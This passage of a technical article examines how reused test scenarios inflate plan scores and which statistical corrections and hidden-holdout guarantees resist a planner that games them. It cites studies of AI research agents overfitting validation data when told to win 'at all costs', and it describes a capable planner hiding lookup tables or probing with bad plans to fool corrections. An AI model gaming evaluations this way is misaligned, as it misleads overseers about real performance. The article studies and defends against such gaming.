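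Later work mostly agrees. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that automatically tune the settings of learning algorithms and found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of runs. Bertran and colleagues describe the effect in the other runs as usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the default settings would have done better.

AI research agents are a harder test because they can try hundreds of ideas. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier agents' medal rates in competitions would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had chosen their final entries by true test score. After making the evaluation consistent and hiding the labels, the researchers concluded that noisy evaluation had caused this apparent overfitting and that the agents had not memorized data.

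Bertran and colleagues ran Claude-based agents on eight machine-learning tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only scores, and their results on the reused data and on held-out data stayed close throughout. Bertran and colleagues propose that this happened because good strategies are short. They gave fresh agents descriptions of the original agents' strategies in at most 32 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words), which is too short to hold a lookup table with 13,600 entries. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original agent's result or beat it.

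They then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score "at all costs". For several tasks, they also made memorizing more rewarding by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. This time, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. Fresh agents given a short description couldn't reproduce these gains.

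The closest parallel to scenario planning is in *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), where agents write programs that play games, and each program must then handle new random versions of the game on its own. Testing and the hidden final exam use the same game engine, so model error is zero. Across 527 programs that the agents chose to measure, their measurements were not consistently higher or lower than the exam results. But in 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agents ended themselves, the agent's final check included only versions of the game it had already used.

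Huang and Xiao also paused some sessions and continued each one twice, once with the old practice games and once with fresh ones from the same generator. For Claude Fable 5, the fresh games led to a better final program in all nine pairs that finished, by 12.4 points on average. Two other models showed no clear effect. One was already close to a perfect score, and the other often didn't use the practice games. So reusing the games seems to have made Fable 5's final programs worse, apart from any effect on the accuracy of its scores.

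### When a strong planner stops being a natural analyst

The reassuring results come mostly from tests with many items and few queries. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples per task. Even the voting attack would gain only about 5 points from 300 queries on a yes-or-no test of that size. In the Kaggle photo competition that Blum and Hardt examined, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, about nine each, on 3,600 public test items. A water agency with 400 scenarios and an optimizer that needs thousands of scores has far fewer items and far more queries.

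Still, many queries alone don't produce a lookup plan. In the lake study, the MORO search tried 6,000 candidates for every scenario in its set, and most of its final plans performed well on new scenarios. The voting attack could have fitted the set perfectly with far fewer queries. The lake search didn't fit its set perfectly, presumably because its plans couldn't use irrelevant details to tell scenarios apart, and because an evolutionary algorithm makes poor use of the scores it discards.

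Both of these protections can fail against a stronger planner. It may write its plans as computer code, which can contain any table or scrambling rule, and it may keep a log of every score to consult later. It may also submit plans it knows to be bad in order to learn from their scores, which a natural analyst has no reason to do. The voting attack was published in 2015, so a planner that has read widely doesn't need to invent it.

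If the agency asks for the plan with the highest ensemble score and accepts any plan a computer can run, the lookup plan is a correct answer. A weak optimizer misses it and returns a sensible plan. As the search improves, it becomes more likely to find the lookup plan or a similar one, unless something other than the score counts against such plans.

A planner's behaviour depends on its instructions and access as well as its ability. Bertran and colleagues got both kinds of behaviour from the same agents, and in the Quran project two capable agents with identical instructions behaved in opposite ways. An agency therefore can't assume that a planner with a good record on score-only tests will behave the same way when it has the scenarios on file. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) raises a related problem for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that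 score well on a fixed benchmark. According to the paper, some existing corrections account for the number of candidates but assume that nobody chose them using the evaluation data.

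## Corrections that assume the plans were not shaped to the test

Four common ways to correct a winning score for luck are shrinkage, subtracting the expected maximum of the noise, bootstrap correction and cross-validation. Each assumes something about where the candidate plans came from, and a planner who has the scenarios can violate that assumption.

Two plans from the running example show the difference. The honest winner is the best of the 1,000 plans whose writers never saw a score. The lookup plan stores answers for the 400 test scenarios and performs like an ordinary plan on other scenarios. The table shows what the agency would report for each plan after each correction, if the plans' errors are independent.

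| Correction | Honest winner | Lookup plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 100% |
| Shrinkage | 78% | 89% |
| Subtracting the expected maximum | 75% | 93% |
| Bootstrap | 78% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, repeating only the choice of plan | 77% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, repeating all the planning without the held-out scenarios | 77% | 70% |
| *True generator score* | *78%* | *70%* |

### Shrinkage

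Written as a formula, the shrinkage used earlier to estimate the honest winner's true rate is:

corrected score = average + weight × (score − average)

weight = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of noise)

In the running example, the weight is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.000525), or about 0.63. Applying it lowers the score of the winning plan that was not shaped to the test from 82% to the correct 78%.

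The same formula gives the lookup plan 70 + 0.63 × 30, or 89%. This is 19 points too high, and the lookup plan still ranks first. Using a different average or weight would not change its rank, because shrinkage preserves the order of the scores when all the plans have the same positive weight.

Even when no plan was shaped to the test, the agency needs an accurate estimate of the noise. If the plans' errors have a correlation of 0.5, only half of the noise variance affects the differences between plans, and the weight should be 0.77. An agency that used 0.63 would report 77% for the winner instead of 78.6%.

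In practice the agency has to estimate the variances. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a version called empirical Bayes, which estimates the spread of true values from the scores themselves and each option's noise from that option's own results. For a pass rate, the usual noise estimate is score × (1 − score) / 400. At a score of 100% this estimate is zero, so the weight is 1 and the lookup plan keeps its full 100%.

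A planner who can submit many plans can also distort the estimated spread of true rates. If 50 of the 1,000 plans were lookup plans, the estimated spread would be far too large, and each lookup plan's corrected score would be about 97% even with the correct noise figure.

Some newer methods deliberately shrink extreme scores less. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed one for A/B tests at Meta, which are experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product. The method gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the observed effect. For a result at distance d from the average, with noise variance s² and overall prior variance τ, the correction is

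4s²d / (d² + τ + 4s²)

As d becomes very large, this approaches zero, so the method leaves the strongest results almost unchanged. In the running example, it lowers the honest winner's score by 1.4 points and the lookup plan's by only 0.7, to 99.3%.

Mudd and colleagues report less bias and more accurate uncertainty intervals than existing methods, even when the modelling assumptions are substantially wrong. Their approach makes sense for A/B tests, where a product team can't design a feature around the random assignment of users. But in a scenario test, an extreme score may mean that the planner had access to the scenarios.

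### Is a Bayesian posterior immune to selection?

Shrinkage is a simple case of Bayesian updating. The agency starts with a prior, its belief about how good plans tend to be, and combines it with a likelihood, the probability of each score given a plan's true rate. The result is the posterior, its updated belief about the plan.

The statistician Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior needs no correction for selection. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), he reasoned that a posterior already accounts for all the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the option before or after seeing the results. In the running example, once the agency has all 1,000 scores, being told which plan scored highest adds no information, because the scores already show it.

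*Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) expresses the same point as a difference between two posterior means, one that uses the fact that the option won and one that doesn't. If both use all the data, the difference is zero. The other plans can still affect the estimate. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Senn in which the treatments are related compounds. The posterior for the winner depends on the number of other compounds and their average result, but not on the fact that it won.

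The argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. If the agency's prior had a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 3, the weight would be 0.994 and the honest winner would keep its 82%. Selection would still make no difference to the posterior, but the agency would have started with a bad prior. Dawid accepted that some priors give unreasonable answers, and he blamed the priors rather than Bayesian updating.

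The prior also has to match how the candidates arose. Mudd and colleagues say the posterior needs no adjustment if a company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, but does need it if the company tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful tests. Different changes each have their own true effect, drawn from the prior. Repeated tests of one change share a single true effect, so the company is only selecting among different draws of noise.

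The voting attack with scrambled rainfall digits resembles the second case. All 1,000 rules had a true rate of 70%, so the correct prior for them has no spread and the correct weight is zero. An agency that used the 3-point spread would correct the final rule's score from 87% to 81%, above the honest winner.

For the lookup plan, the likelihood is wrong as well. Let y be a plan's score, θ its true rate and h how the planner made it, including what the planner had seen. The posterior is then

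p(θ | y, h) ∝ p(θ | h) × p(y | θ, h)

For a plan written without access to the test, the last term is a bell curve around θ with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For a complete lookup plan, y is 100% whatever θ is. The score then carries no information about θ, so a Bayesian who knew h would ignore it and estimate 70%.

An agency that doesn't know h can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Under the ordinary model, a plan has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing all 400 scenarios. So even if the agency initially thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the plan was a lookup plan, a perfect score would make it almost sure that it was.

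But a planner who expects this check can aim for a lower score. The ordinary plan fails in 120 of the 400 scenarios. If the planner stores answers for 48 of those, the plan scores 82%, the same as the honest winner, but its true success rate is still 70%. The agency can't tell from the score alone which kind of plan it has. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its estimate of the true rate is 74%, but that depends on an assumption about planners that it can't check with the 400 scenarios.

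To model h properly, the agency would need to know what feedback the planner received, how many candidates it tried, what kinds of rules it could write, and how it used each score. If the planner is a search program that the agency can run, the agency could model h by simulation. It would draw many artificial ensembles, run the search on each, and compare the winning scores with the same plans' results on a large new sample. But an agency that can draw new scenarios can also test the submitted plan on them. If the planner is a person or an AI system that adapts to the correction, the agency would also have to model that response.

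### Subtracting the expected maximum

Another approach is to work out how high the best score would rise by luck alone and subtract that amount:

corrected score = winning score − s × m(K)

Here s is the noise and m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. For two equally good options with noise s₁ and s₂, Berman and colleagues derive an expected inflation of √((s₁² + s₂²) / (2π)), which is 0.56s when s₁ and s₂ both equal s. For 1,000 plans, m(K) is 3.24, so the agency subtracts 3.24 × 2.3, or 7.4 points.

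This assumes that the plans are equally good, the errors are independent and the agency knows K. The honest winner's score falls from 82% to 75%, which is about 3 points too low, because the 1,000 plans aren't equally good and part of the winner's lead is real. If the true rates follow a bell curve with variance τ, the right amount to subtract is

m(K) × s² / √(s² + τ)

which is 4.5 points here. On average this gives the same result as shrinkage.

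The lookup plan falls to 93%. To bring it down to 70%, the agency would have to subtract about 13 times the noise, which corresponds to a K of about 10^37 under the √(2 ln K) approximation. But the planner may have written only one plan, in which case K is 1 and the agency subtracts nothing. If the agency instead counts every reactive plan the planner could have written, the limit is more than 300 points and no plan would have a usable score.

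### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the inflation from the ensemble itself, so the agency doesn't need a formula for the noise or its correlations. The procedure is:

1. Draw 400 scenarios from the existing 400 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Score all the plans on the new set and pick the best.
3. Subtract that plan's score on the original 400 from its score on the new set.
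4. Repeat this a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the original winning score.

The bootstrap assumes that the new sets differ from the original ensemble in the same way that the original ensemble differs from the generator. This is only partly true, because noise in the original scores makes the plans look further apart than they are, so luck decides the winner less often in the new sets. In the running example, the bootstrap estimate is about 3.9 points of inflation, compared with the actual 4.5. If all the plans were equally good, it would capture only about 71% of the inflation on average.

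Berman and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap fails when two averages are equal, because their maximum has a kink at that point. Statisticians have proposed several fixes, such as drawing fewer observations each time, but the analyst has to choose a setting for them. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, a version with very small samples overcorrected, giving estimates that were too low.

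The bootstrap also can't produce a drought worse than any in the original ensemble. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, studied this problem for insurance. They used a risk measure that gives extra weight to large losses, so a few missing extreme cases can make a risk look much too small. In one example, a highly risk-averse insurer should charge at least 3.27 for a risk with an average loss of 2.4, but even with 500 past losses its estimate of that minimum would usually be too low. A bootstrap based on a standard fitted distribution didn't adequately correct the underestimate. Their own methods fit the distribution with particular attention to the tail.

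The bootstrap does not correct the lookup plan's score. Every redrawn scenario comes from the original 400, so the table always has a matching row. The plan scores 100% on every redrawn set, and the differences are all zero. The agency would take this stability as a sign that the score was reliable.

### How the corrections compare when the options are fixed

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants split between two options. They varied the difference between the options from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes and ran each setting 20,000 times. They also tested cross-fitting, in which the analyst chooses the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two estimates.

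No method was best in every case. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were nearly equal. Bootstrap methods often had low average squared error when the options differed moderately. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected score did best, because there was little inflation to remove and the corrections added noise.

In a second simulation, based on data from the A/B-testing company Optimizely, 82% of the options had no effect and the number of options ranged from two to ten. Cross-fitting again had the least bias with few options, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew.

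The best correction also depends on what the agency wants to know. Berman and colleagues distinguish the gap between the winner's score and its own true value from the gap between that score and the true value of the best option. In the running example, these gaps are 4.5 and 2.5 points. The 2-point difference is the regret, or what the agency loses by not choosing the truly best plan. A water agency that wants to forecast how its chosen plan will perform needs to correct for the 4.5 points.

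In the simulations, choosing by the uncorrected scores from all the data worked best for minimizing regret. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) that the usual corrections fix the estimate but don't help find a better policy. They propose changing the search so that it also favors policies whose improvement is likely to be statistically significant on held-out data. Such policies tend to stay closer to current practice.

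In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the options exist before the experiment starts, so the results provide little evidence about plans that someone fitted to the test data.

### Cross-validation within the ensemble

In five-fold cross-validation, the agency divides the 400 scenarios into five groups of 80. It makes a plan using 320 scenarios, scores it on the other 80, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. It then averages the five scores to get the estimate.

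How well this works depends on how much of the planning the agency repeats. If it scores a finished plan on each of the five groups, the average is just the original ensemble score. For the 1,000 plans written without access to the test, the agency only needs to repeat the choice of plan. The best plan on 320 scenarios has a true rate of 77.4% on average, and the remaining 80 scenarios give an unbiased estimate of that rate. The estimate is slightly below the honest winner's 77.7% because each choice uses fewer scenarios.

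If the lookup plan is on the list, repeating only the choice of plan doesn't help. The lookup plan wins all five times, and it also scores 100% on each group of 80, because its table includes those scenarios too. The agency has to rebuild the table each time from only the other 320 scenarios. The new table then has no row for any of the 80, and the plan's score on them falls to about 70%.

An optimizer creates the same problem if the agency runs it once on the whole ensemble and then cross-validates the choice among the resulting plans, because every plan was developed using the held-out scenarios. The agency has to restart the search for each group, without that group's scenarios. In the lake study, the search used 15 million model runs, and five-fold cross-validation would take another 60 million.

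Related scenarios also have to stay in the same set. The Bureau of Reclamation's ensemble, for example, has three versions of each river-flow trace. If two are in the planning set and the third is in the test set, the planner already knows when the test drought begins.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, shows that repeating only part of the procedure can make the estimate worse. The problem is to choose who should receive a treatment, such as a discount, when there is only enough money for some people. An analyst learns a rule from past records and uses the same records to estimate how well the rule would do. The estimate combines a model's predictions with a correction based on the difference between actual and predicted outcomes.

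Li tested two uses of data splitting in eight simulated settings where the true effects were known:

- Refitting only the prediction model on separate data, while keeping the rule fixed, increased the bias by 16% to 36%. The rule had picked people whose recorded outcomes were partly lucky. A model trained on those same outcomes had absorbed some of the luck, which left less for the correction to add. A model trained on separate data had not, so the correction put the optimism back.
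- Relearning the rule itself without the held-out data reduced the bias by 58% to 92%.

Seven of the eight settings used the same underlying set of people, so they aren't eight independent confirmations. Li also repeated the first comparison with different types of model for the rule and the predictions. Refitting only the prediction model still increased the optimism on four of five datasets and made almost no difference on the fifth.

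Relearning the rule for each group also changes what is estimated, from the value of the one rule trained on all the data to the average value of the rules that the learning procedure produces. These values can be close when the procedure is stable. In two of Li's settings, the relearned estimate removed 89% and 69% of the error even when judged against the true value of the original rule.

Cross-validation can't remove an error that all the groups share. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to 90% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the full dose. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin predicts that the full dose is best and gives 95% of the highest possible benefit, when it actually gives none. With enough data, every half of the sample gives the same wrong line, so splitting the data doesn't expose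 the error. In the refugee simulation, a more sophisticated evaluation that used bootstrapping also still reported substantial false gains.

Even a complete rerun requires a planner who hasn't seen the held-out scenarios. The agency can restart a search program from a clean copy if it also deletes any saved candidates and any settings tuned on earlier runs. But analysts who have spent months studying failures in all 400 scenarios can't forget what they learned, so the agency would need to replace them with five new teams, each with access to only 320 scenarios. An AI model that saw the scenarios in its training data would need retraining without them.

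A planner who wants a high score can exploit this. When the agency asks for a plan based on 320 scenarios, the planner can hand in the full table of 400. Each of the five tests then gives 100%, and the ensemble has no other scenarios that could expose the problem.

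## Guarantees that hold however the plan was chosen

A planner who hands in a finished lookup plan can defeat every correction that reuses the 400 known scenarios. Other results limit the sampling error of any plan, including one written to deceive. They depend on when the agency drew the scenarios, how much the planner has learned about them, or who ran the search. They don't require the planner to be honest, forgetful or short of computing power.

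### One test on fresh hidden scenarios

The agency can ask for a final plan, then draw 400 new scenarios from the generator and score the plan on them once. The planner has never seen these fresh hidden scenarios, and they played no part in choosing the plan.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the margin of error. Take a fixed plan whose result in each scenario lies between 0 and 1, and n independent scenarios. For every positive number t, the sampling error satisfies

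mean of exp(t × error) ≤ exp(t²/(8n))

If the error exceeds a with probability p, the left side is at least p × exp(ta), so p is at most exp(t²/(8n) − ta). This is smallest when t = 4na, which leaves

probability that the score is more than a too high ≤ exp(−2na²)

Setting the right side to 5% with n = 400 gives a = √(ln 20 / 800) = 0.061. With 95% confidence, the score is at most 6.1 points too high.

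The lookup plan passes in about 70% of the new scenarios, so the agency can be 95% confident that its generator score is at least 64%. The same margin of about 6 points applies to the honest winner, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the plan was written. Hoeffding's inequality allows for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail results near 70%, an exact calculation narrows the margin to about 4 points.

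The planner must not be able to predict the draw. A computer usually generates scenarios from a starting number called a seed, so a planner who has the generator's code and guesses the seed can produce the hidden scenarios in advance and add them to the table. The plan must also start each scenario with no memory of earlier ones; otherwise, its results are no longer independent.

The agency also can't use the fresh scores to pick a winner. Suppose it draws a separate set of 400 scenarios for each of 1,000 plans and announces the highest score. Each score is fair on its own, but the highest one again reflects better luck than average. The agency should choose the winner first, using any scenarios it likes, and only then draw the fresh ones.

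### Plans listed in advance

One hidden ensemble can serve many plans if they all exist before the draw. The chance that at least one of K plans is overrated by more than a can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is K × exp(−2na²). Statisticians call this the union bound. It gives a uniform guarantee, meaning one that holds for every plan on the list at once, so it still holds if someone picks a plan after seeing all the scores. The margin at 95% confidence is

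a = √(ln(20K) / (2n))

| Plans on the list | Margin with 400 scenarios | Scenarios needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 600 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 points | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 points | 3,400 |
| All reservoir rules with 34 settings of 60 values each | 42 points | 28,000 |
| All plans that 1,000 bits can describe | 93 points | 139,000 |

The agency can define the list without writing it out, for example as every plan that a 1,000-bit file can describe, provided it fixes the file format before it draws the scenarios. But 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text, and the margin is already so wide that the guarantee is useless with 400 scenarios. A lookup plan that stores one yes-or-no choice per year for each scenario needs at least 13,600 bits.

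The agency can also give each plan its own margin according to its length. If no plan's file is the beginning of another plan's file, a plan of b bits gets the margin

√((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n))

and all these margins hold together with 95% confidence. An agency that subtracts them from the scores penalizes lookup plans for the length of their tables.

These margins are often much wider than the errors that occur in practice. For example, Bertran and colleagues used 32-token strategy descriptions, which take about 530 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin would be 0.19 for a score between 0 and 1, far more than the gaps they found when agents saw only scores.

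### Counting the answers instead of the plans

A planner who gets feedback can write plans that were not listed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, handle this by counting the possible answers. A planner who has received k bits of feedback about the hidden ensemble has seen one of at most 2^k possible answers, so any fixed rule for turning answers into plans can produce at most 2^k different next plans. The union bound then applies to those plans.

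An exact score on 400 pass-or-fail scenarios has 401 possible values. After the agency releases one such score, the margin for the planner's next plan grows from 6.1 to 10.6 points. After ten scores, the margin is 28 points.

The voting attack requires only one bit of information about each of its 1,000 rules, namely whether the rule scored above average, so the margin for its final plan is 93 points. The attack inflated the score by 17 points in the water example and 31 points on a yes-or-no test, both well within that margin.

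Releasing less information helps more than the number of bits suggests. In Nakkiran and Błasiok's method, the agency reports only whether a plan passed a fixed bar on the hidden ensemble, and it stops after the first pass. Every answer until then is "fail", so the planner could have written the whole sequence of plans in advance by assuming that each one would fail. The margin for 1,000 attempts is therefore the same as for a list of 1,000 plans, 11.1 points. The voting attack can't work because the agency gives the same answer for all the weak rules.

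If the agency allows k passes before stopping and s attempts in total, the chance of accepting a bad plan is at most s^k times the chance for a single fixed plan. Allowing two passes in 1,000 attempts gives the same bound as a list of a million plans, with a margin of 14.5 points.

The bar must be set at the required true pass rate plus the margin. With 400 hidden scenarios, an agency that wants a true pass rate of at least 75% and allows up to 1,000 attempts must set the bar at 86.1%. A good plan with a true rate of 78% would almost never clear it. With 10,000 hidden scenarios, the bar drops to 77.2%, and the same plan clears it about 97% of the time.

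### How much the chosen plan reveals about the ensemble

The union bound counts every plan the planner could have submitted, however unlikely. Another approach measures how strongly the submitted plan actually depends on the scenarios. The *mutual information* I between the ensemble and the plan is

I = mean of ln(probability of the ensemble given the plan / probability of the ensemble)

The mean is over many repetitions of the process in which the agency draws an ensemble and the planner chooses a plan. With natural logarithms, I is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the planner ignores the ensemble.

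Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for independent scenarios and scores between 0 and 1,

mean sampling error ≤ √(I / (2n))

The proof resembles the earlier one for the best of K plans. For a plan that has nothing to do with the ensemble, the mean of exp(t × error) is at most exp(t²/(8n)), as before. A general inequality says that letting the plan depend on the ensemble adds at most I to the logarithm:

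t × mean error ≤ I + t²/(8n)

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(8nI) gives the result. When the planner picks from a list of K plans, the mutual information I is at most ln K. For 1,000 plans and 400 scenarios, the mean error is therefore at most 9.3 points. The earlier formula for the largest of K errors gives the same limit when the noise is at its maximum of 2.5 points.

For the bound to guarantee a mean error within 5 points, the plan can reveal at most 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) about all 400 scenarios together. Any method of choosing plans that inflates scores by 30 points on average must produce plans that reveal at least 72 nats (104 bits). The bound reaches 100 points at 800 nats, or 2 nats per scenario.

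A lookup plan goes far beyond this, since its table contains the first season's rainfall of every scenario to many decimal places. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the mutual information is infinite, and the bound therefore empty, when the data and output are both continuous and the data fully determine the output. So the bound can also be empty for an ordinary optimizer that adjusts continuous settings, even if its plans are barely overfitted. Rounding the settings or adding noise to them makes the information finite. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) interprets several common training techniques, such as adding noise to each optimization step, as ways to reduce the mutual information.

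The bound also covers only the average error. A planner who submits an honest plan 19 times out of 20 and a lookup plan the other time inflates scores by only 1.5 points on average, which is no comfort to the agency that gets the lookup plan. Xu and Raginsky also give a version that limits the probability of a large error. For scores between 0 and 1, an error within a with probability 1 − β requires

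n = (2/a²) × (I/β + ln(2/β))

When I is 2 nats, the margin for 400 scenarios at 95% confidence is 47 points. Dwork and colleagues get stronger control with *max-information*, which uses the largest ratio of the two probabilities instead of the average logarithm of that ratio. If the max-information is k bits, the plan's dependence on the ensemble can multiply the probability of any bad outcome by at most 2^k.

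Neither quantity is visible in a single plan, because both describe how the planner would have responded to other ensembles. The agency usually doesn't know how the planner would have responded, but it can control what information the planner receives.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. In a scenario test, the agency would keep one ensemble open for the planner to study freely and another hidden. It would also set a threshold T for an acceptable difference between a plan's scores on the two ensembles, a noise level σ, and a budget B.

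1. The program adds random noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. The planner submits a plan, and the program computes its average score on both ensembles.
3. The program draws more noise, of scale 4σ, and adds it to the threshold for this comparison.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than the noisy threshold, the program reports the open score. The planner could have calculated this alone, so the only new information is that the scores are close.
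5. If they differ by more, the program reports the hidden score plus noise of scale σ. It then reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A plan with a lookup table for the open ensemble scores 100% on that ensemble and about 70% on the hidden ensemble. The program would report roughly 70% and deduct one unit from the budget.

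The guarantee relies on *differential privacy*, a concept from research on protecting personal data. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any single item in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(ε). Such a procedure can't memorize scenarios, because its output would be almost as likely if any one of them were replaced.

This can be turned into a limit on overfitting in a few lines. Suppose the planner's final plan comes out of an ε-private process. Take one scenario from the hidden ensemble, replace it with a new draw, and run the process again. The resulting plan has never had anything to do with the scenario we removed, so its expected score on that scenario is just its expected generator score. Privacy means that the original plan's expected score on the same scenario can be at most exp(ε) times as high. This holds for every scenario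 in the ensemble, so

mean hidden score ≤ exp(ε) × mean generator score

With ε = 0.05 and a mean generator score of 70%, the mean hidden score is at most 73.6%.

Two other properties make this useful against a strong planner. Nothing the planner does with private answers can make them less private, so cleverness and computing power don't help. The privacy loss from many answers also adds up predictably, even if each question depends on earlier answers.

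Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data, with 10,000 items each in the training and holdout sets. Each item had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least as large as the typical noise. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, overfitting to the holdout set essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

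The analyst in these experiments was careless, not hostile, and the noise was smaller than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. If the agency wants all the answers for 1,000 plans to be within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, their theorem requires about 17 million hidden scenarios. If the agency drew a new set for each plan, it could get the same accuracy with 530 scenarios per plan, or 530,000 in total.

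A hostile planner can also use up the budget. Ten different lookup plans for the open ensemble would exhaust a budget of 10, and the agency would then need a new hidden ensemble to continue. Under the pass-or-fail method, failed plans don't use up the allowance of passes, but they still count toward the total number of attempts.

An agency with a working generator therefore mostly doesn't need the reusable holdout. The method makes more sense when new scenarios are scarce, for example when they come from a historical record or from computationally demanding climate models. But those collections tend to be small, and the formal guarantee needs large ones.

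### Why the limit is about n² answers

Such a method can give only a limited number of accurate answers. Replacing one scenario changes an average over n scenarios by at most 1/n, and the privacy loss from k noisy answers grows roughly as √k. To keep the total loss constant, the agency must add noise of about √k/n to each answer, so the answers remain accurate only while k is well below n².

Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, showed that in general no efficient program can do much better. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) explains the attack behind this result. The analyst asks specially designed questions. If the answers are accurate and based on the sample, they gradually reveal which items it contains. After about n² questions, the analyst knows the sample and can ask a question whose answer on the sample is badly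 wrong.

A program might escape the attack by using knowledge of the wider distribution, not just its sample, so the attack encrypts the questions. Each data item contains its own secret key, which the program needs to read a question's value for that item. Because the program has only the keys in its sample, it learns nothing about a question beyond its values on those items. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as does most of cryptography.

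One objection is that the contest is unfair because this analyst chose the distribution and holds all the keys. Someone who already knows the full distribution has little reason to ask about it. Nissim and colleagues therefore split the adversary into a sampler, who chooses the distribution, and an analyst, who asks the questions, and let no information pass between them. They call this a *balanced* adversary.

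Their attack still succeeds with about n² questions. It uses an encryption system in which anyone with a public master key can encrypt a value for a particular item, but only someone with that item's secret key can decrypt it. Every data item includes the master key, so the analyst can learn the key by asking for one bit at a time, then continue as in the earlier attack. This requires public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than before, and Nissim and colleagues prove that any balanced attack with the same structure requires it too. They also show that no attack of this kind can defeat every program with unlimited computing power. It is not known whether such a program could answer many more questions from a balanced adversary.

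*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can reach n² without random noise if the analyst has limited computing power. The program extracts a few random bits from the sample and stretches them into a longer sequence that the analyst can't tell from real randomness.

An analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic program fail after roughly n questions. The analyst lists every sample the program might have, works out how the program would respond to each possible question, and asks one for which any accurate answer would rule out a constant fraction of the list. The analyst repeats this until only the true sample remains. If the program has b random bits, the analyst needs about n + b questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the program needs about n² random bits to answer n² questions accurately.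 The first version of the paper, from July 2026, proved the result only in special settings. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues obtained the more general proof using ChatGPT.

An agency that publishes exact or rounded averages is running a deterministic program. Rounding reduces the number of possible answers, which helps when there are few questions, but it doesn't replace random noise when there are many questions.

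In the lake study, the MORO optimizer made 300,000 evaluations on 50 scenarios, far more than n², which is 2,500. Most of its plans still did well on new scenarios, but no method of this kind could have guaranteed accurate scores for that many evaluations against every possible planner.

The limit also assumes that the program has only its n samples. A water agency with a generator can draw more whenever it wants, and a planner with the generator's code can do so without asking the agency.

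### When the agency prescribes the decision rule

The *scenario approach*, a method from control engineering, gives much smaller margins by restricting how the plan is chosen. The agency specifies an optimization problem and accepts only its solution.

Suppose the agency sets a fixed emergency reserve at the smallest amount that covers the shortfall in all 400 scenarios. The worst scenario alone then determines the size of the reserve. The reserve's failure rate can exceed ε only if all 400 shortfalls fall outside the worst fraction ε of possible shortfalls, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^400. With 95% confidence, the reserve therefore fails in at most 0.75% of the scenarios the generator can draw.

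Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extended this to problems with d settings. The problem must be *convex*: if two plans are acceptable in a scenario, every mixture of the two is also acceptable, and the cost function has a single valley. The rule chooses the cheapest plan that is acceptable in all N scenarios. Writing C(N, i) for the number of ways to pick i scenarios out of N,

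probability that the failure rate exceeds ε ≤ sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i)

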